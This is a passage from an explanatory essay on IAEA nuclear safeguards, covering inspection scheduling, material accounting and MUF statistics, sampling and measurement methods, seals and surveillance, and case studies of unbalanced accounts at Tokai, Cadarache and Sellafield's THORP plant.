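The IAEA calls the level of deterrence this provides "essentially non-quantifiable". The risk of exposure should matter most to a government that wants to keep its programme secret or fears sanctions. It would do much less to deter one that planned to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and announce its weapon anyway.

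John Jennekens, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, and Lovett observed in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (1989) that many member states were putting more emphasis on assurance that no diversion had occurred than on deterring it. A delay of a few weeks matters less if the purpose is to reassure neighbours that a state has kept its promises over the past year.

The critics are right about metal and pure compounds. Weekly inspections would mean more than four times as many visits and still leave governments only days to respond, so limiting how much of this material a state holds would probably do more to prevent it from quickly building a weapon. The objection is weaker for spent fuel and low-enriched uranium because they take months to convert, and an inspection early in that period could leave time for a response.

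### Why some states get fewer inspections

The Safeguards Criteria set inspection frequency by the type of facility and the quantity and type of material. Countries with large civil programmes complained that this produced too many inspections. In the early 2000s the IAEA began to relax the schedule for states that had an Additional Protocol and for which it had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

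In those states, the agency extended the timeliness goal for spent fuel at reactors from three months to a year because, Larrimore explains, it assumed it would probably detect secret preparations for reprocessing. Without a reprocessing plant, a state cannot use the plutonium in spent fuel, so inspectors have less reason to count it every three months. According to Nuclear Policy 101, the Additional Protocol reduced routine inspections at light-water reactors from four a year to one.

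The longer goal saves effort, but it relies on inspectors finding a hidden plant, which is harder than counting fuel assemblies. Cochran cites a Sandia Laboratories study estimating that six technicians could prepare a plant and produce its first kilograms of plutonium in about eight months. Such a small project might escape notice, and a state could then remove spent fuel after an annual inspection and extract the plutonium well before the next one.

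The IAEA now plans inspections country by country. *Examining Inspection Frequency under the State-Level Concept* (2018), an IAEA symposium paper, describes a move away from applying rules mechanically to each facility. For each step on a state's possible routes to a weapon, planners estimate the time available to detect it. They then set a target, such as a given probability of detecting the loss of one SQ within a set period, and choose how often to inspect and how much to check.

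The same spent fuel can therefore justify different schedules, because a state with a working reprocessing plant could use it much sooner than a state without one. Planners also consider the quality of the state's own accounting, its past cooperation, and whether it allows short-notice visits and remote data transmission.

Inspectors can sometimes make fewer visits without giving up coverage. At some fuel fabrication plants, the operator enters production and shipping data in an electronic mailbox almost as soon as the work happens. Inspectors arrive on random dates, at short notice, and compare the plant with the latest entries. Because the operator cannot know which entries they will check, a few visits can deter false reports throughout the year.

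Enrichment plants need closer attention than the one-year goal for low-enriched uranium suggests. The analyst Marvin Miller, quoted by Cochran, notes that a centrifuge plant typically reaches full production within hours of being reconfigured. At plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, the IAEA can therefore send inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice to check for uranium enriched above the declared level.

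Larrimore asks on what basis the IAEA could decide how often to search a country for undeclared activities, and whether it could legally justify deadlines for finding them. Conversion times cannot provide that basis for undeclared plants. The agency can estimate how long it would take to convert a can of plutonium and set an inspection date accordingly, but it may not know when activity at a secret plant began.

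## How a facility's account is kept and checked

Inspectors can find a loss only by comparing the material in a facility with what its account lists. At a reactor, the account is little more than a list of numbered fuel assemblies. At a plant that makes the fuel, the account must track uranium as it changes from gas to powder to pellets to finished rods, including the uranium that ends up as scrap or waste.

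*Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (Reardon, Mullen and Harms, 1981) models a plant that turns 200 tonnes of uranium a year, enriched to 3%, into reactor fuel. The work was done for a US programme that supports IAEA safeguards. At that enrichment, 2,500 kg of uranium contains one SQ, so inspectors want to be able to detect a loss of that size. The measurement data are more than forty years old, but the accounting still works the same way. In one version of the model, the plant holds 5,386 items on the day of its inventory.

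| Material | Items | Uranium per item (kg) | Total uranium (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the feed from the enrichment plant | 20 | 1,450 | 29,000 |
| Uranium dioxide powder | 990 | 13 | 12,870 |
| Fuel pellets, in containers | 510 | 13 | 6,630 |
| Other oxide powder | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Scrap for recycling | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Waste | 500 | 0.5 | 250 |
| Miscellaneous | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
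| Finished fuel rods | 2,016 | 2.9 | 5,846 |
| **Total** | **5,386** | | **67,596** |

### The operator's books

Each account covers one material balance area (MBA). The operator must be able to measure everything that crosses the area's boundary and take stock of everything inside it. Most facilities are a single MBA, while large or complicated ones have several. Smaller areas make it easier to locate a loss, but each extra boundary requires more measurements. A state can also ask for a separate MBA around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can check what enters and leaves that step without studying the process.

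The operator measures the material at key measurement points, where it is in a form that can be weighed or analysed. If the model plant is a single MBA, these points would include the scale for arriving cylinders, the storerooms, the station where workers load pellets into rods, and the place where waste leaves.

The account is kept in batches, each an amount of material whose quantity and composition are based on one set of measurements. In the model, 30 containers of powder make up one batch, and each cylinder is a separate batch. For enriched uranium, the operator records the grams of total uranium and uranium-235. A four-character code gives the physical form, the chemical form, the type of container and whether the material has been in a reactor. For example, BQ2F stands for fresh fuel assemblies made of dioxide.

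The operator records all changes in a general ledger. The operator starts from the last physical inventory, adds every increase and subtracts every decrease. The result is the book inventory, the amount that should be in the MBA at that moment. Shipping papers, weighing records and laboratory results support each entry. When correcting an entry, the operator must identify the original so that an inspector can trace the change.

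Moving a container within the MBA does not change the account, but some processes change it without anything crossing the boundary. Blending can turn enriched uranium into natural uranium for accounting purposes, and a reactor uses up uranium and makes plutonium. The operator must report these changes too.

Receipts need special treatment because two plants measure the same material. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), the receiving plant first reports a delivery using the supplier's figure. If it later obtains a different result, it reports the shipper/receiver difference as an adjustment, dated to the day it established the new figure. For example, if the supplier measured 100 kg of uranium in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the difference is 5 kg.

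Small differences are normal because no two scales agree perfectly, but they can accumulate. The model plant receives about 138 cylinders a year. If its scale reads 0.1% low, each cylinder seems to be 1.45 kg short, which adds up to about 200 kg a year. A state could also remove material in transit and blame the loss on the scales. The IAEA therefore looks at the running total as well as each delivery.

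The national authority must report each inventory change to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. A cylinder that arrives on 1 March may not appear in a report until 30 April. After the physical inventory, the state has 30 days to send a list of every batch found and a material balance report, which summarises the year. The state must also send a special report if a loss exceeds an agreed limit.

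At its headquarters, the IAEA matches reported shipments with the receipts that other plants and countries report. An operator who diverted fuel and recorded it as shipped would therefore need the named recipient to report a false receipt. The IAEA sends states the results of this matching twice a year.

### Closing the account

For the yearly physical inventory, the operator's staff list every item in the MBA and determine how much nuclear material each contains, from new measurements or earlier ones. They then subtract the total from the book inventory. The result is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

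MUF = (beginning inventory + increases − decreases) − ending inventory

With invented figures for the year's movements, the model plant's account might look like this.

| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 67,600 |
| Receipts, at the supplier's figures | +200,100 |
| Shipper/receiver difference | −100 |
| Fuel shipped | −198,500 |
| Measured waste discarded | −900 |
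| **Book inventory** | **68,200** |
| Ending physical inventory | −67,900 |
| **MUF** | **300** |

The missing 300 kg of uranium contains 9 kg of uranium-235, about an eighth of one SQ. The shortfall is well within the range of measurement error, since Reardon and colleagues calculated a standard deviation (sigma-MUF) of 596 kg for this plant. The ending inventory of 67,900 kg becomes the beginning inventory of the next period.

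MUF should be zero where the operator only counts items. If a store received 100 sealed cans, shipped none and now holds 99, measurement error cannot explain the missing can. Someone has made a mistake in the records or moved the can, and inspectors need to find out which.

In a bulk-handling facility, where uranium passes through as gas, liquid or powder, inspectors expect material unaccounted for (MUF) to differ from zero. The operator cannot count the uranium as separate items, and every weighing and analysis has some error. MUF can be negative, in which case the plant appears to have gained uranium.

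Some uranium, known to safeguards specialists as hold-up, also stays in the equipment after the plant shuts down, as dust in filters or a coating inside pipes. The operator has to declare it as part of the physical inventory, but usually has to estimate it from a model of the equipment. These estimates are less certain than ordinary accounting measurements, so operators try to clean out as much as possible before taking inventory. The coating on fixed pipes may come off only when the plant is dismantled.

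Hold-up can look like a loss. If 200 kg of powder settles in the filters and the operator's estimate misses it, MUF for that year rises by 200 kg. If workers recover the powder the following year, MUF falls by the same amount, because the new inventory includes uranium that the previous one left out. The IAEA also adds up MUF over several years, and the two errors cancel in that total. Repeated small diversions and a steadily growing deposit would both increase the total, so inspectors cannot tell them apart from the total alone.

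The IAEA tells operators that material unaccounted for (MUF) is an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion, and is not in itself a sign of diversion. Measurement errors can distort this estimate. If 700 kg were really missing but errors made the remaining stock look 400 kg larger than it was, the MUF would be 300 kg.

A small MUF does not prove honest accounting either. Suppose the operator removes 500 kg of uranium and records it as discarded waste. The book inventory and the physical inventory both fall by 500 kg, and MUF stays the same. The IAEA calls entries that can be misused in this way "MUF tuners". Waste suits this purpose because it is hard to measure. In the model, the random error in sampling and analysing waste is almost 9%, compared with about 0.1% for uranium dioxide powder. Inspectors therefore have to verify discards as well as stocks.

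### The plant and its records

A state must give the IAEA preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and more detailed plans later. The IAEA uses this information to define the MBAs and choose the measurement points. Once the plant is complete, inspectors compare the building with the plans. They return periodically to look for changes, such as an undeclared pipe around a measurement point, which would let uranium leave without an entry in the ledger. The IAEA keeps the right to make these checks until it has confirmed that the plant is decommissioned.

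Inspectors go through the ledger and its supporting documents. They check the entries against the plant's operating records, including calibrations and production data, and against the reports the state sent to the IAEA. They then update the book inventory to show how much uranium should be there on the day of the inspection.

These comparisons mean that fraud takes more work. To hide a missing batch of powder, an operator might have to change the ledger, the weighing records, the production data and the reports. But comparing records will not reveal a false figure that appears in all of them, so inspectors also have to measure the material.

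### Choosing what to measure

Inspectors cannot measure all 5,386 items at the model plant precisely, so they take samples. They first divide the stock into strata, which are groups of items similar in form and composition that the operator measured in the same way. Each row of the inventory table above is one stratum. Grouping the items lets inspectors use a suitable instrument for each stratum and avoids comparing a fuel rod with a bag of waste.

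They then select items at random within each stratum, because an operator who knew which ones they would choose could falsify the others. The number of items they need follows from a short calculation. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each. To obtain one SQ of 8 kg, the state has to empty at least four cans. If inspectors check n of the N cans, each emptied can has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. The chance that all d emptied cans escape is roughly (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. Setting this equal to b, the risk of missing them all that inspectors are willing to accept, gives the IAEA's formula:

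n = N(1 − b^(1/d)), rounded up

With N = 100, d = 4 and b = 0.1, the formula gives 43.8, so inspectors need to check 44 cans for a 90% chance of selecting at least one emptied can. A 50% chance requires 16 cans, and a 20% chance requires six. The IAEA commonly uses these three levels and calls them high, medium and low. The formula slightly overstates the risk of missing all four emptied cans because it treats the chances of missing each one as independent. If inspectors miss one emptied can, all 44 checks fall on the other 99 cans, so they are slightly more likely to pick each of those. The exact risk of missing all four with a sample of 44 is 9.4%.

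For the same number of emptied cans, inspectors must check more cans in a larger store. In a store of 1,000 cans, the state would still need to empty only four, but inspectors would have to check 438. A country with a large plutonium stock therefore requires a lot of inspection even if it never moves a can.

Low-enriched uranium in small containers is much easier to check. At the model plant, one SQ would fill 193 of the 990 powder containers, and checking 12 at random gives a 90% chance of finding one that was emptied. Each hexafluoride cylinder holds more uranium, so the state would have to empty only two of the 20 to divert one SQ, and inspectors would need to check 14 for the same chance of detection.

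A state could also move material between plants so that inspectors count it twice. For example, it might lend fuel assemblies to a reactor that is short of them, then return them before inspectors reach the plant they came from. To prevent this, the IAEA can inspect the plants at the same time or within a short period.

### Emptied cans and skimmed cans

The calculation assumes that the state empties whole cans, but it could take a little from many cans instead. The IAEA distinguishes three kinds of defect:

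- a gross defect, where all or most of the declared material is missing
- a partial defect, where a substantial part is missing and some remains
- a bias defect, where only a small fraction is missing

In the plutonium store, the state could obtain its 8 kg by emptying four cans, by taking half the contents of eight, or by removing 80 g from each of the 100. To have a 90% chance of selecting at least one falsified can, inspectors need to check 44 cans in the first case and about 25 in the second. In the third, every can is falsified, so they need to check only one, but they must be able to tell that it holds 4% less than declared.

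The state therefore has to choose between leaving a few large defects, which inspectors may not select, and many small ones, which their instruments may not detect. Inspectors respond by checking many items quickly for gross defects, measuring some items with a better instrument, and sending samples from a few to a laboratory.

An imperfect instrument lowers the chance of detection. If inspectors select 44 cans but their detector identifies an emptied can only 80% of the time, the chance of finding at least one of the four emptied cans falls from 90% to about 82%. The detector could miss an emptied can if the state refilled it with a substitute that gives off similar radiation.

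### Weighing, radiation and chemistry

The most accurate way for inspectors to measure uranium in bulk is to weigh the container, take a sample, and have the sample analysed, as described in an IAEA statistics manual (1982). A container with 14.75 kg of pure uranium dioxide holds about 13 kg of uranium, because uranium makes up 88% of the compound's weight. At 3% enrichment, 390 g of that is uranium-235.

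Each step adds its own error. The scale may be slightly off, the laboratory may make a small mistake in the concentration, and the sample may differ from the rest of the container. One chemical method at the IAEA's laboratory uses about 40 mg of uranium, roughly one part in 325,000 of the uranium in that container. Such a small sample works well for uniform powder but poorly for scrap, where one handful may contain much more uranium than the next. In the model, the random error in sampling and analysing scrap is 2%, more than ten times that for clean powder.

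Inspectors cannot cut open a finished fuel rod to take a sample, so they measure its radiation. The rod's gamma rays reveal its enrichment, and a scan along its length can show whether it contains the right pellets.

Inspectors also measure plutonium by counting the neutrons it emits. Some of its isotopes split spontaneously, and each split releases several neutrons at once. A counter around the can detects neutrons that arrive almost together, because their rate depends on the amount of plutonium inside. Uranium splits spontaneously much less often, so inspectors use a small neutron source to make it split.

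These methods leave the item intact but are usually less accurate than chemical analysis. Reardon and colleagues compared three ways of checking the model plant's product, assuming measurement errors of 0.1% for pellets before loading, 0.5% for finished rods and 1% for complete assemblies. A detector that read 1% too high would overstate the uranium in the year's assemblies by about 2,000 kg, or four-fifths of one SQ.

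Measuring the pellets cannot show what happens to them afterwards. A state could let inspectors measure the correct pellets and then replace some of them with pellets of lower enrichment. Reardon and colleagues concluded that inspectors probably could not detect partial or bias defects introduced after loading without an additional measure such as surveillance. They favoured combining some precise measurements of pellets with radiation measurements of rods and simpler checks on assemblies.

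Inspectors also test the operator's instruments, because the account depends on them. For example, they can watch staff calibrate a scale, or give the plant's laboratory a standard of known composition to measure.

### Comparing the two sets of measurements

After measuring a sample, inspectors compare each result with the operator's figure for the same item. Suppose they check 12 of the 990 powder containers and find an average of 50 g less uranium per container than the operator declared. Projected onto the whole stratum, the difference is about 50 kg, which is called the D statistic. Inspectors calculate it for each stratum they have measured and combine the results for the MBA.

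Inspectors compare their measurement of each sampled container with the operator's because the containers hold different amounts. If one holds 12 kg and another 14 kg, an estimate based only on the inspectors' weights would depend on which containers they happened to pick. Taking the difference between the two measurements of the same container removes that variation.

The IAEA then checks whether measurement error could explain D, using years of paired results from past inspections. These show how far operators and inspectors usually differ for each material and method. If D is larger than expected from this record, or if the two results for one container differ widely, inspectors investigate and may take another sample.

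D and MUF respond to different ways of hiding a diversion. If the operator removes uranium and reports the remaining stock correctly, the loss becomes part of MUF and stays hidden only if it passes for measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". In "diversion into D", the operator removes uranium but still lists it as present. The books still balance, so inspectors can discover the loss only by measuring the affected items.

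Inspectors can combine both tests by calculating MUF from their own measurements. In the example above, the operator reported an ending inventory of 67,900 kg and a MUF of 300 kg. If the inspectors estimate an ending inventory of only 67,000 kg and agree with all the other figures, their MUF is 68,200 − 67,000 = 1,200 kg. The IAEA calls this the inspector's estimate of MUF and writes it as MUF − D, where D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors'. Each difference takes the sign its entry has in the balance. Ending inventory is subtracted, so if the operator overstates it by 900 kg, D is −900 kg.

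This helps when a state divides a diversion between the two methods. It might remove 2,500 kg of uranium, let 1,000 kg appear as MUF and hide the other 1,500 kg with false entries. Each part might pass as measurement error, but the inspectors' own balance would include the full 2,500 kg.

The estimate uses the operator's figure, including any falsehood in it, for any stratum in which inspectors have measured nothing. The inspectors' own measurements also add error to the balance. For this kind of diversion, Reardon and colleagues found that the chance of detection tended to fall below the 95% they had planned the inspections to achieve, unless the plant was small or the measurements were very good.

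At the end of this process the IAEA sends the state two statements, one with the results of each inspection and the other with the conclusions the agency drew from its verification.

### Seals and cameras

If inspectors repeated the sampling at every monthly check of the plutonium store, they would need 44 measurements each time. They can avoid most of this by sealing the store after the first check and confirming on the next visit that nobody has opened it. The IAEA calls an unbroken record of this kind continuity of knowledge.

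A seal shows whether someone has opened a door or container, but does not prevent them from opening it. The simplest kind is a numbered device with unique markings that closes a loop of wire. When inspectors remove one, they replace it. An electronic seal monitors a loop of optical fibre and records each time someone opens or closes the loop. Inspectors also have to examine the container and the way the seal is attached, because someone could leave the seal on the door intact and get in through a hole in the back wall.

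Cameras cover places where material has to move, such as a reactor's spent fuel pool. Other instruments measure radiation without an inspector present. At reactors that refuel while running, for example, detectors count the fuel bundles as they leave the core. The state controls the building where this equipment is installed, so the IAEA designs the equipment to reveal tampering and authenticate its data. If the state agrees, the equipment can send the data to Vienna, along with its operating status. Staff may then notice a failed camera within days instead of at the next inspection.

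During the inventory, inspectors can also seal a storeroom until they have time to measure its contents, or seal the containers they have checked so that nobody can present them again.

But an intact seal shows only that the contents have not changed since inspectors applied it. If the state emptied four cans before the first check and the sample of 44 missed them, the account will remain false even if the seal is never broken. Measuring a new random sample of 44 the following year would raise the overall chance of selecting an emptied can from about 90% to 99%. Relying on the seal saves inspectors that work but leaves the chance at about 90%.

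A broken seal or a gap in the video does not prove that anyone took material, because operators sometimes have to break a seal in an emergency and equipment can fail. The IAEA resolves such cases by measuring the material again, so seals and cameras supplement accountancy. Inspectors need access to the material to do this, as the loss of continuity of knowledge in Iran since June 2025 has shown.

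The IAEA normally uses two containment or surveillance measures together, such as a seal and a camera, where material would be difficult to measure again. Spent fuel in a welded canister is one example, because inspectors cannot easily examine it once it is in long-term storage. For steps such as welding a canister shut, the agency can use a system that compares the operator's declarations with data from IAEA instruments almost immediately. The operator welds the canister only after the system sends notice that the two match and the IAEA has the data it needs.

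## What measurement error hides at large plants

In a reprocessing plant, the plutonium spends most of the process dissolved in acid, in tanks and pipes behind thick shielding, so nobody can count or weigh it. The operator has to calculate the amount from the volume of liquid in a tank and the concentration in a small sample. A large plant may handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so an error of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten SQs.

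### Random and systematic error

Random error changes from one measurement to the next, so an operator can reduce it by measuring repeatedly and taking the average. Systematic error stays the same over a series of measurements, for example because a technician calibrated the instrument slightly wrong, and repetition does nothing to remove it. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, a manual for accounting software from Sandia National Laboratories, gives the model that safeguards statisticians commonly use:

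measured amount = true amount × (1 + r + s)

The random part, r, takes a new value with every measurement. The systematic part, s, keeps its value until the next calibration.

Random and systematic errors add up differently over a year. Suppose the plant measures its 8,000 kg in 400 batches of 20 kg, and both errors have a standard deviation of 1%. The random error in a batch is then about 200 g. Some measurements are too high and others too low, so the total random error grows only with the square root of the number of batches, to 0.2 × √400 = 4 kg. The systematic error is also about 200 g per batch, but it has the same sign every time, so it reaches 80 kg over 400 batches.

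Recalibrating more often helps if each calibration has its own independent error, which Burr, Bonner and colleagues call short-term systematic error in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*. With monthly calibrations, the 80 kg would fall to about 23 kg. Recalibration does not remove other errors, such as a mistake in the reference standard that the laboratory uses each time.

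The size of the errors is uncertain. Burr and colleagues compare two ways of estimating it for a gamma-ray measurement of enrichment. Adding up the known sources of error gave a random error of roughly 0.5 to 1%. Comparing operators' results with inspectors' gave 2 to 4% for the uranium-235 in drums of uranium dioxide. Relying on the first estimate would make the accounting seem more sensitive to missing material than it is.

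### How the errors add up

An error in any of the four amounts that make up MUF changes the result. Sigma-MUF is the standard deviation in MUF that these errors together would produce if nothing were missing. To find it, statisticians square the error in each amount, add the squares and take the square root.

Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* includes one correction to this sum. If the same instrument measures the opening and closing inventories without recalibration, its systematic error affects both, and most of it cancels when the operator subtracts one inventory from the other.

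With invented figures, suppose the plant measures 8,000 kg of incoming plutonium to within 0.8%, or 64 kg, and 8,000 kg of outgoing plutonium to within 0.6%, or 48 kg. It also holds 400 kg at the start and end of the year, each measured to within 1%, or 4 kg. Even if none of the inventory error cancels, sigma-MUF is

√(64² + 48² + 4² + 4²) ≈ 80 kg

The inventories contribute almost nothing to the result. To improve this account, the operator would have to measure the flow of plutonium through the plant more accurately.

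The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects when an operator closes the balance at each type of plant. It set these values in the 1970s from operating experience and considers them achievable in normal operation. The last column below shows how much material a plant could process in a year before sigma-MUF reached one SQ, assuming the uranium is low-enriched.

| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty | Annual throughput at which sigma-MUF equals one SQ |
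|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.002 (0.2%) | 37,500 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.003 (0.3%) | 25,000 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.005 (0.5%) | 1,600 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 0.010 (1%) | 800 kg of plutonium |

Measurement error is a bigger problem at plutonium plants, because their measurements are less accurate and their SQ is much smaller. Expected uncertainties are even larger for stores of scrap (4%) and waste (25%).

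The fuel plant that Reardon and colleagues modelled has a sigma-MUF of 596 kg, which is 0.3% of the 200 tonnes of uranium the plant processes each year and fits the table well. One SQ at that plant is 2,500 kg of uranium, more than four times sigma-MUF, so a loss of that size would stand out from measurement error.

### Testing for a loss

Inspectors test MUF against the hypothesis that nothing is missing, in which case it should vary around zero with a standard deviation of sigma-MUF. They investigate if MUF exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches smaller losses but produces more false alarms.

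For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm threshold is 1.645 times sigma-MUF, or about 132 kg at the reprocessing plant. If a state removes 8 kg, MUF varies around 8 kg instead of zero, and measurement error has to add another 124 kg to set off the alarm. The chance of that is about 6%.

| Plutonium removed in a year | SQs | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
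| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 200 kg | 25 | 80% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

Testing the account would detect the loss of one SQ only slightly more often than raising an alarm at random in one year out of 20. At the model fuel plant, the same test would detect that loss more than 99% of the time.

In the last row of the table, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 times sigma-MUF to have a 95% chance of detection, so it must be 3.29 × 80 = 263 kg. To detect 8 kg with the same confidence, the plant would have to reduce its sigma-MUF by a factor of about 33, to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its throughput.

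The IAEA's advisers recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95% with a false-alarm rate below 5%. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms to catch more diversions, as airports did after the September 2001 attacks. Kuperman and colleagues, including Lyman, later warned that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off.

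At a plant this large, changing the alarm threshold does little to help inspectors detect a loss of 8 kg. If they accepted a false-alarm rate of 20%, they would detect that loss about 23% of the time, and most of those alarms would have gone off with nothing missing. Accounting systems usually use a higher threshold, which Burr and colleagues put at two to three times sigma-MUF. At three times sigma-MUF, a loss of 8 kg has about a 0.2% chance of triggering an alarm, and a loss has to reach 372 kg for a 95% chance of detection.

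### Closing the account more often

The plant handles about 154 kg of plutonium a week, so a 1% measurement error is only about 1.5 kg. If a state took 8 kg in a single week, a weekly balance should reveal it. Inspectors would have to raise the alarm threshold to about 3.1 times sigma-MUF, because 52 tests a year give 52 chances of a false alarm. They would still detect the loss about 98% of the time if they knew exactly how much plutonium was in the plant at the start and end of the week.

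Lyman estimates that a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment and resolving discrepancies. A plant that took inventory every week would therefore have no time to operate. Near-real-time accountancy avoids the shutdown by estimating the stock while the plant runs, using measurements of tanks and equipment, and models where measurement isn't possible.

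These estimates add their own error. If they raise the weekly sigma-MUF from 1.5 to 5 kg, the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss falls from 98% to about 7%. Kuperman and colleagues report that one system for measuring plutonium in the equipment at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant had an uncertainty of 6%.

Slow diversion is even harder to detect. A state that removed 8 kg evenly over a year would take about 154 g a week, a tenth of even the lower weekly sigma-MUF. Adding up the 52 weekly results doesn't help, because each week's closing inventory is the next week's opening inventory, so these cancel out and the sum is the annual MUF.

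The statisticians Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech proved a more general result, which Sandia National Laboratories summarise. If inspectors don't know the pattern of a slow loss, the best test for detecting it over a fixed period uses only the total balance for that period. Testing each interim balance, or combining the balances with different weights, gives a lower chance of detection at the same false-alarm rate. Dividing a plant into smaller areas has the same effect. Avenhaus and Jaech considered only random error, but Burr and Hamada later showed that systematic error doesn't remove the limitation.

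Frequent balances are still useful because they can reveal a sudden loss months before the annual inventory and show roughly when it happened. This is consistent with the large gains Gupta and colleagues found in some simulations.

Sequential tests combine the evidence from a series of balances. An error in one inventory raises one MUF and lowers the next, so consecutive values are correlated. Statisticians first remove this correlation and rescale the values to a standard deviation of one. They can then apply Page's test, in which they keep a running score. After each balance, they add the new value to the score, subtract a fixed allowance, and reset the score to zero if it is negative.

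For example, with an allowance of 0.5, the values 0.3, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.6 give scores of 0, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.2. The score keeps rising even though none of the four values is remarkable alone. Shoman's manual shows how analysts can set the alarm level by simulating the plant without losses, then simulate losses to see how often the test detects them.

Page's test can raise an alarm before the end of the year, but it can't recover information lost to measurement error. The same is true of machine learning software that uses only the accounting data. It could learn the plant's normal pattern of errors very well and still be unable to tell an 8 kg loss from an 80 kg systematic error without other data.

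### Monitoring the process

One source of such data is the equipment the operator uses to run the plant. If a pump moves 1,000 litres of solution from one tank to another, the level should fall in the first tank and rise by a matching amount in the second. A mismatch can show up within hours, even if nobody knows the plant's yearly throughput to better than 80 kg.

Process monitoring detects departures from normal operation well, but it is less effective against a state that removes plutonium through a normal operation, such as sampling or waste discharge, and keeps each removal within the usual variation. Inspectors also can't easily convert an unusual tank level into kilograms of missing plutonium, which makes it hard to combine with MUF in a single test.

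Some reactors now under development would bring these problems to reactor safeguards, where inspectors have mostly been able to count fuel assemblies. A pebble-bed reactor uses hundreds of thousands of graphite balls, which each contain a few grams of uranium, move through the core and have no serial numbers. If a pebble contains 7 g of uranium enriched to 8.5%, a state would need about 126,000 fresh pebbles for one SQ. Inspectors would depend on a counter to detect a diversion, though one that large would be hard to hide if the counter were reliable.

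A molten-salt reactor with liquid fuel has no separate fuel items to count, because the uranium is dissolved in hot salt that circulates through the core. Some of the uranium is used up there, and some turns into plutonium. The operator has to calculate how much uranium and plutonium the reactor consumed and produced during the year. Any error in that calculation goes into sigma-MUF, along with the errors in measuring a radioactive liquid whose composition keeps changing.

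### Three accounts that did not balance

The first case is a mixed-oxide fuel plant at Tokai, Japan. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operator, PNC, noticed that a lot of plutonium powder was sticking to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. PNC and the Los Alamos laboratory built a system to measure this hold-up without dismantling anything, but its measurements had an uncertainty of about 15%.

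By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium. A 15% uncertainty on that amount is about 10 kg, more than one SQ. Lyman explains that even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA couldn't rule out with 95% confidence that someone had diverted 8 kg. The IAEA asked PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and analyse the powder chemically, and PNC refused.

The Nuclear Control Institute, a US advocacy group, made the dispute public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, recovered the powder and replaced old gloveboxes, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg, which could still exceed one SQ. Reaching that figure had taken more than two years from the disclosure, compared with the IAEA's timeliness goal of one month for unirradiated plutonium.

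Hold-up also surprised the operator of a fuel plant at Cadarache, France. When the plant closed in 2004, Areva estimated that its gloveboxes held about 8 kg of plutonium. By October 2009 workers had recovered 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg. In both countries the plutonium seems to have been in the equipment all along, but nobody could confirm that without taking the equipment apart.

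The second case is the reprocessing plant at Tokai, which had been running since 1977. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the incoming spent fuel should have contained, a shortfall of about 25 SQs, or nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed. A few months later, Japan revised its explanation of the shortfall.

| Explanation | Plutonium (kg) |
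|---|---|
| Discarded in high-level liquid waste | 106 |
| Decayed into americium-241 | 29 |
| Left in the metal tubes that had held the fuel | 12 |
| Still unexplained | 59 |
| **Total** | **206** |

Lyman doubts that Japan could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste and in the fuel tubes is hard to measure. The fuel's original isotopic composition, which determines how much plutonium decays, was also uncertain. If 206 kg was nearly 3% of the total, the plant had processed about 7,000 kg, and the unexplained 59 kg is a little over 0.8% of that. Measurement error of the size the IAEA expects could explain the entire 59 kg, but it could also hide the diversion of several SQs, and the accounting can't distinguish between the two.

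In the third case, material was really lost from the process, but nobody had diverted it. At the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) in Sellafield, Britain, a feed pipe leaked next to one of the two tanks where the operator, BNFL, measured incoming material. Over about nine months, 83.4 cubic metres of dissolved fuel escaped, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium.

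The leak had been going on for eight months when BNFL's safeguards department noticed an unusual shipper/receiver difference in March 2005. Confirming the leak took another month, and the public learned of it on 9 May. Material accountancy revealed the problem before the plant's safety instruments, several of which were faulty. But 190 kg is almost 24 SQs, and the IAEA and Euratom, the European agency that inspected THORP, both aimed to detect the loss of one SQ within a month.

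In 2001, BNFL and Euratom officials described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as "fully operational". After the leak, BNFL said its accounting system was designed to provide overall balances, not to track material in near real time. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff. He also found no sign that Euratom, which ran its own statistical tests on the plant's data, had noticed the leak any sooner.

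THORP is the most informative of the three cases because investigators later knew that the material had left the process and how much. In the worked example above, an annual test would detect a loss of 190 kg about 77% of the time, so its eventual detection isn't surprising. The delay is more worrying, since BNFL had no reason to hide the leak, while a state diverting plutonium would also try to falsify the measurements.

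### Miller's critique and the IAEA's answer

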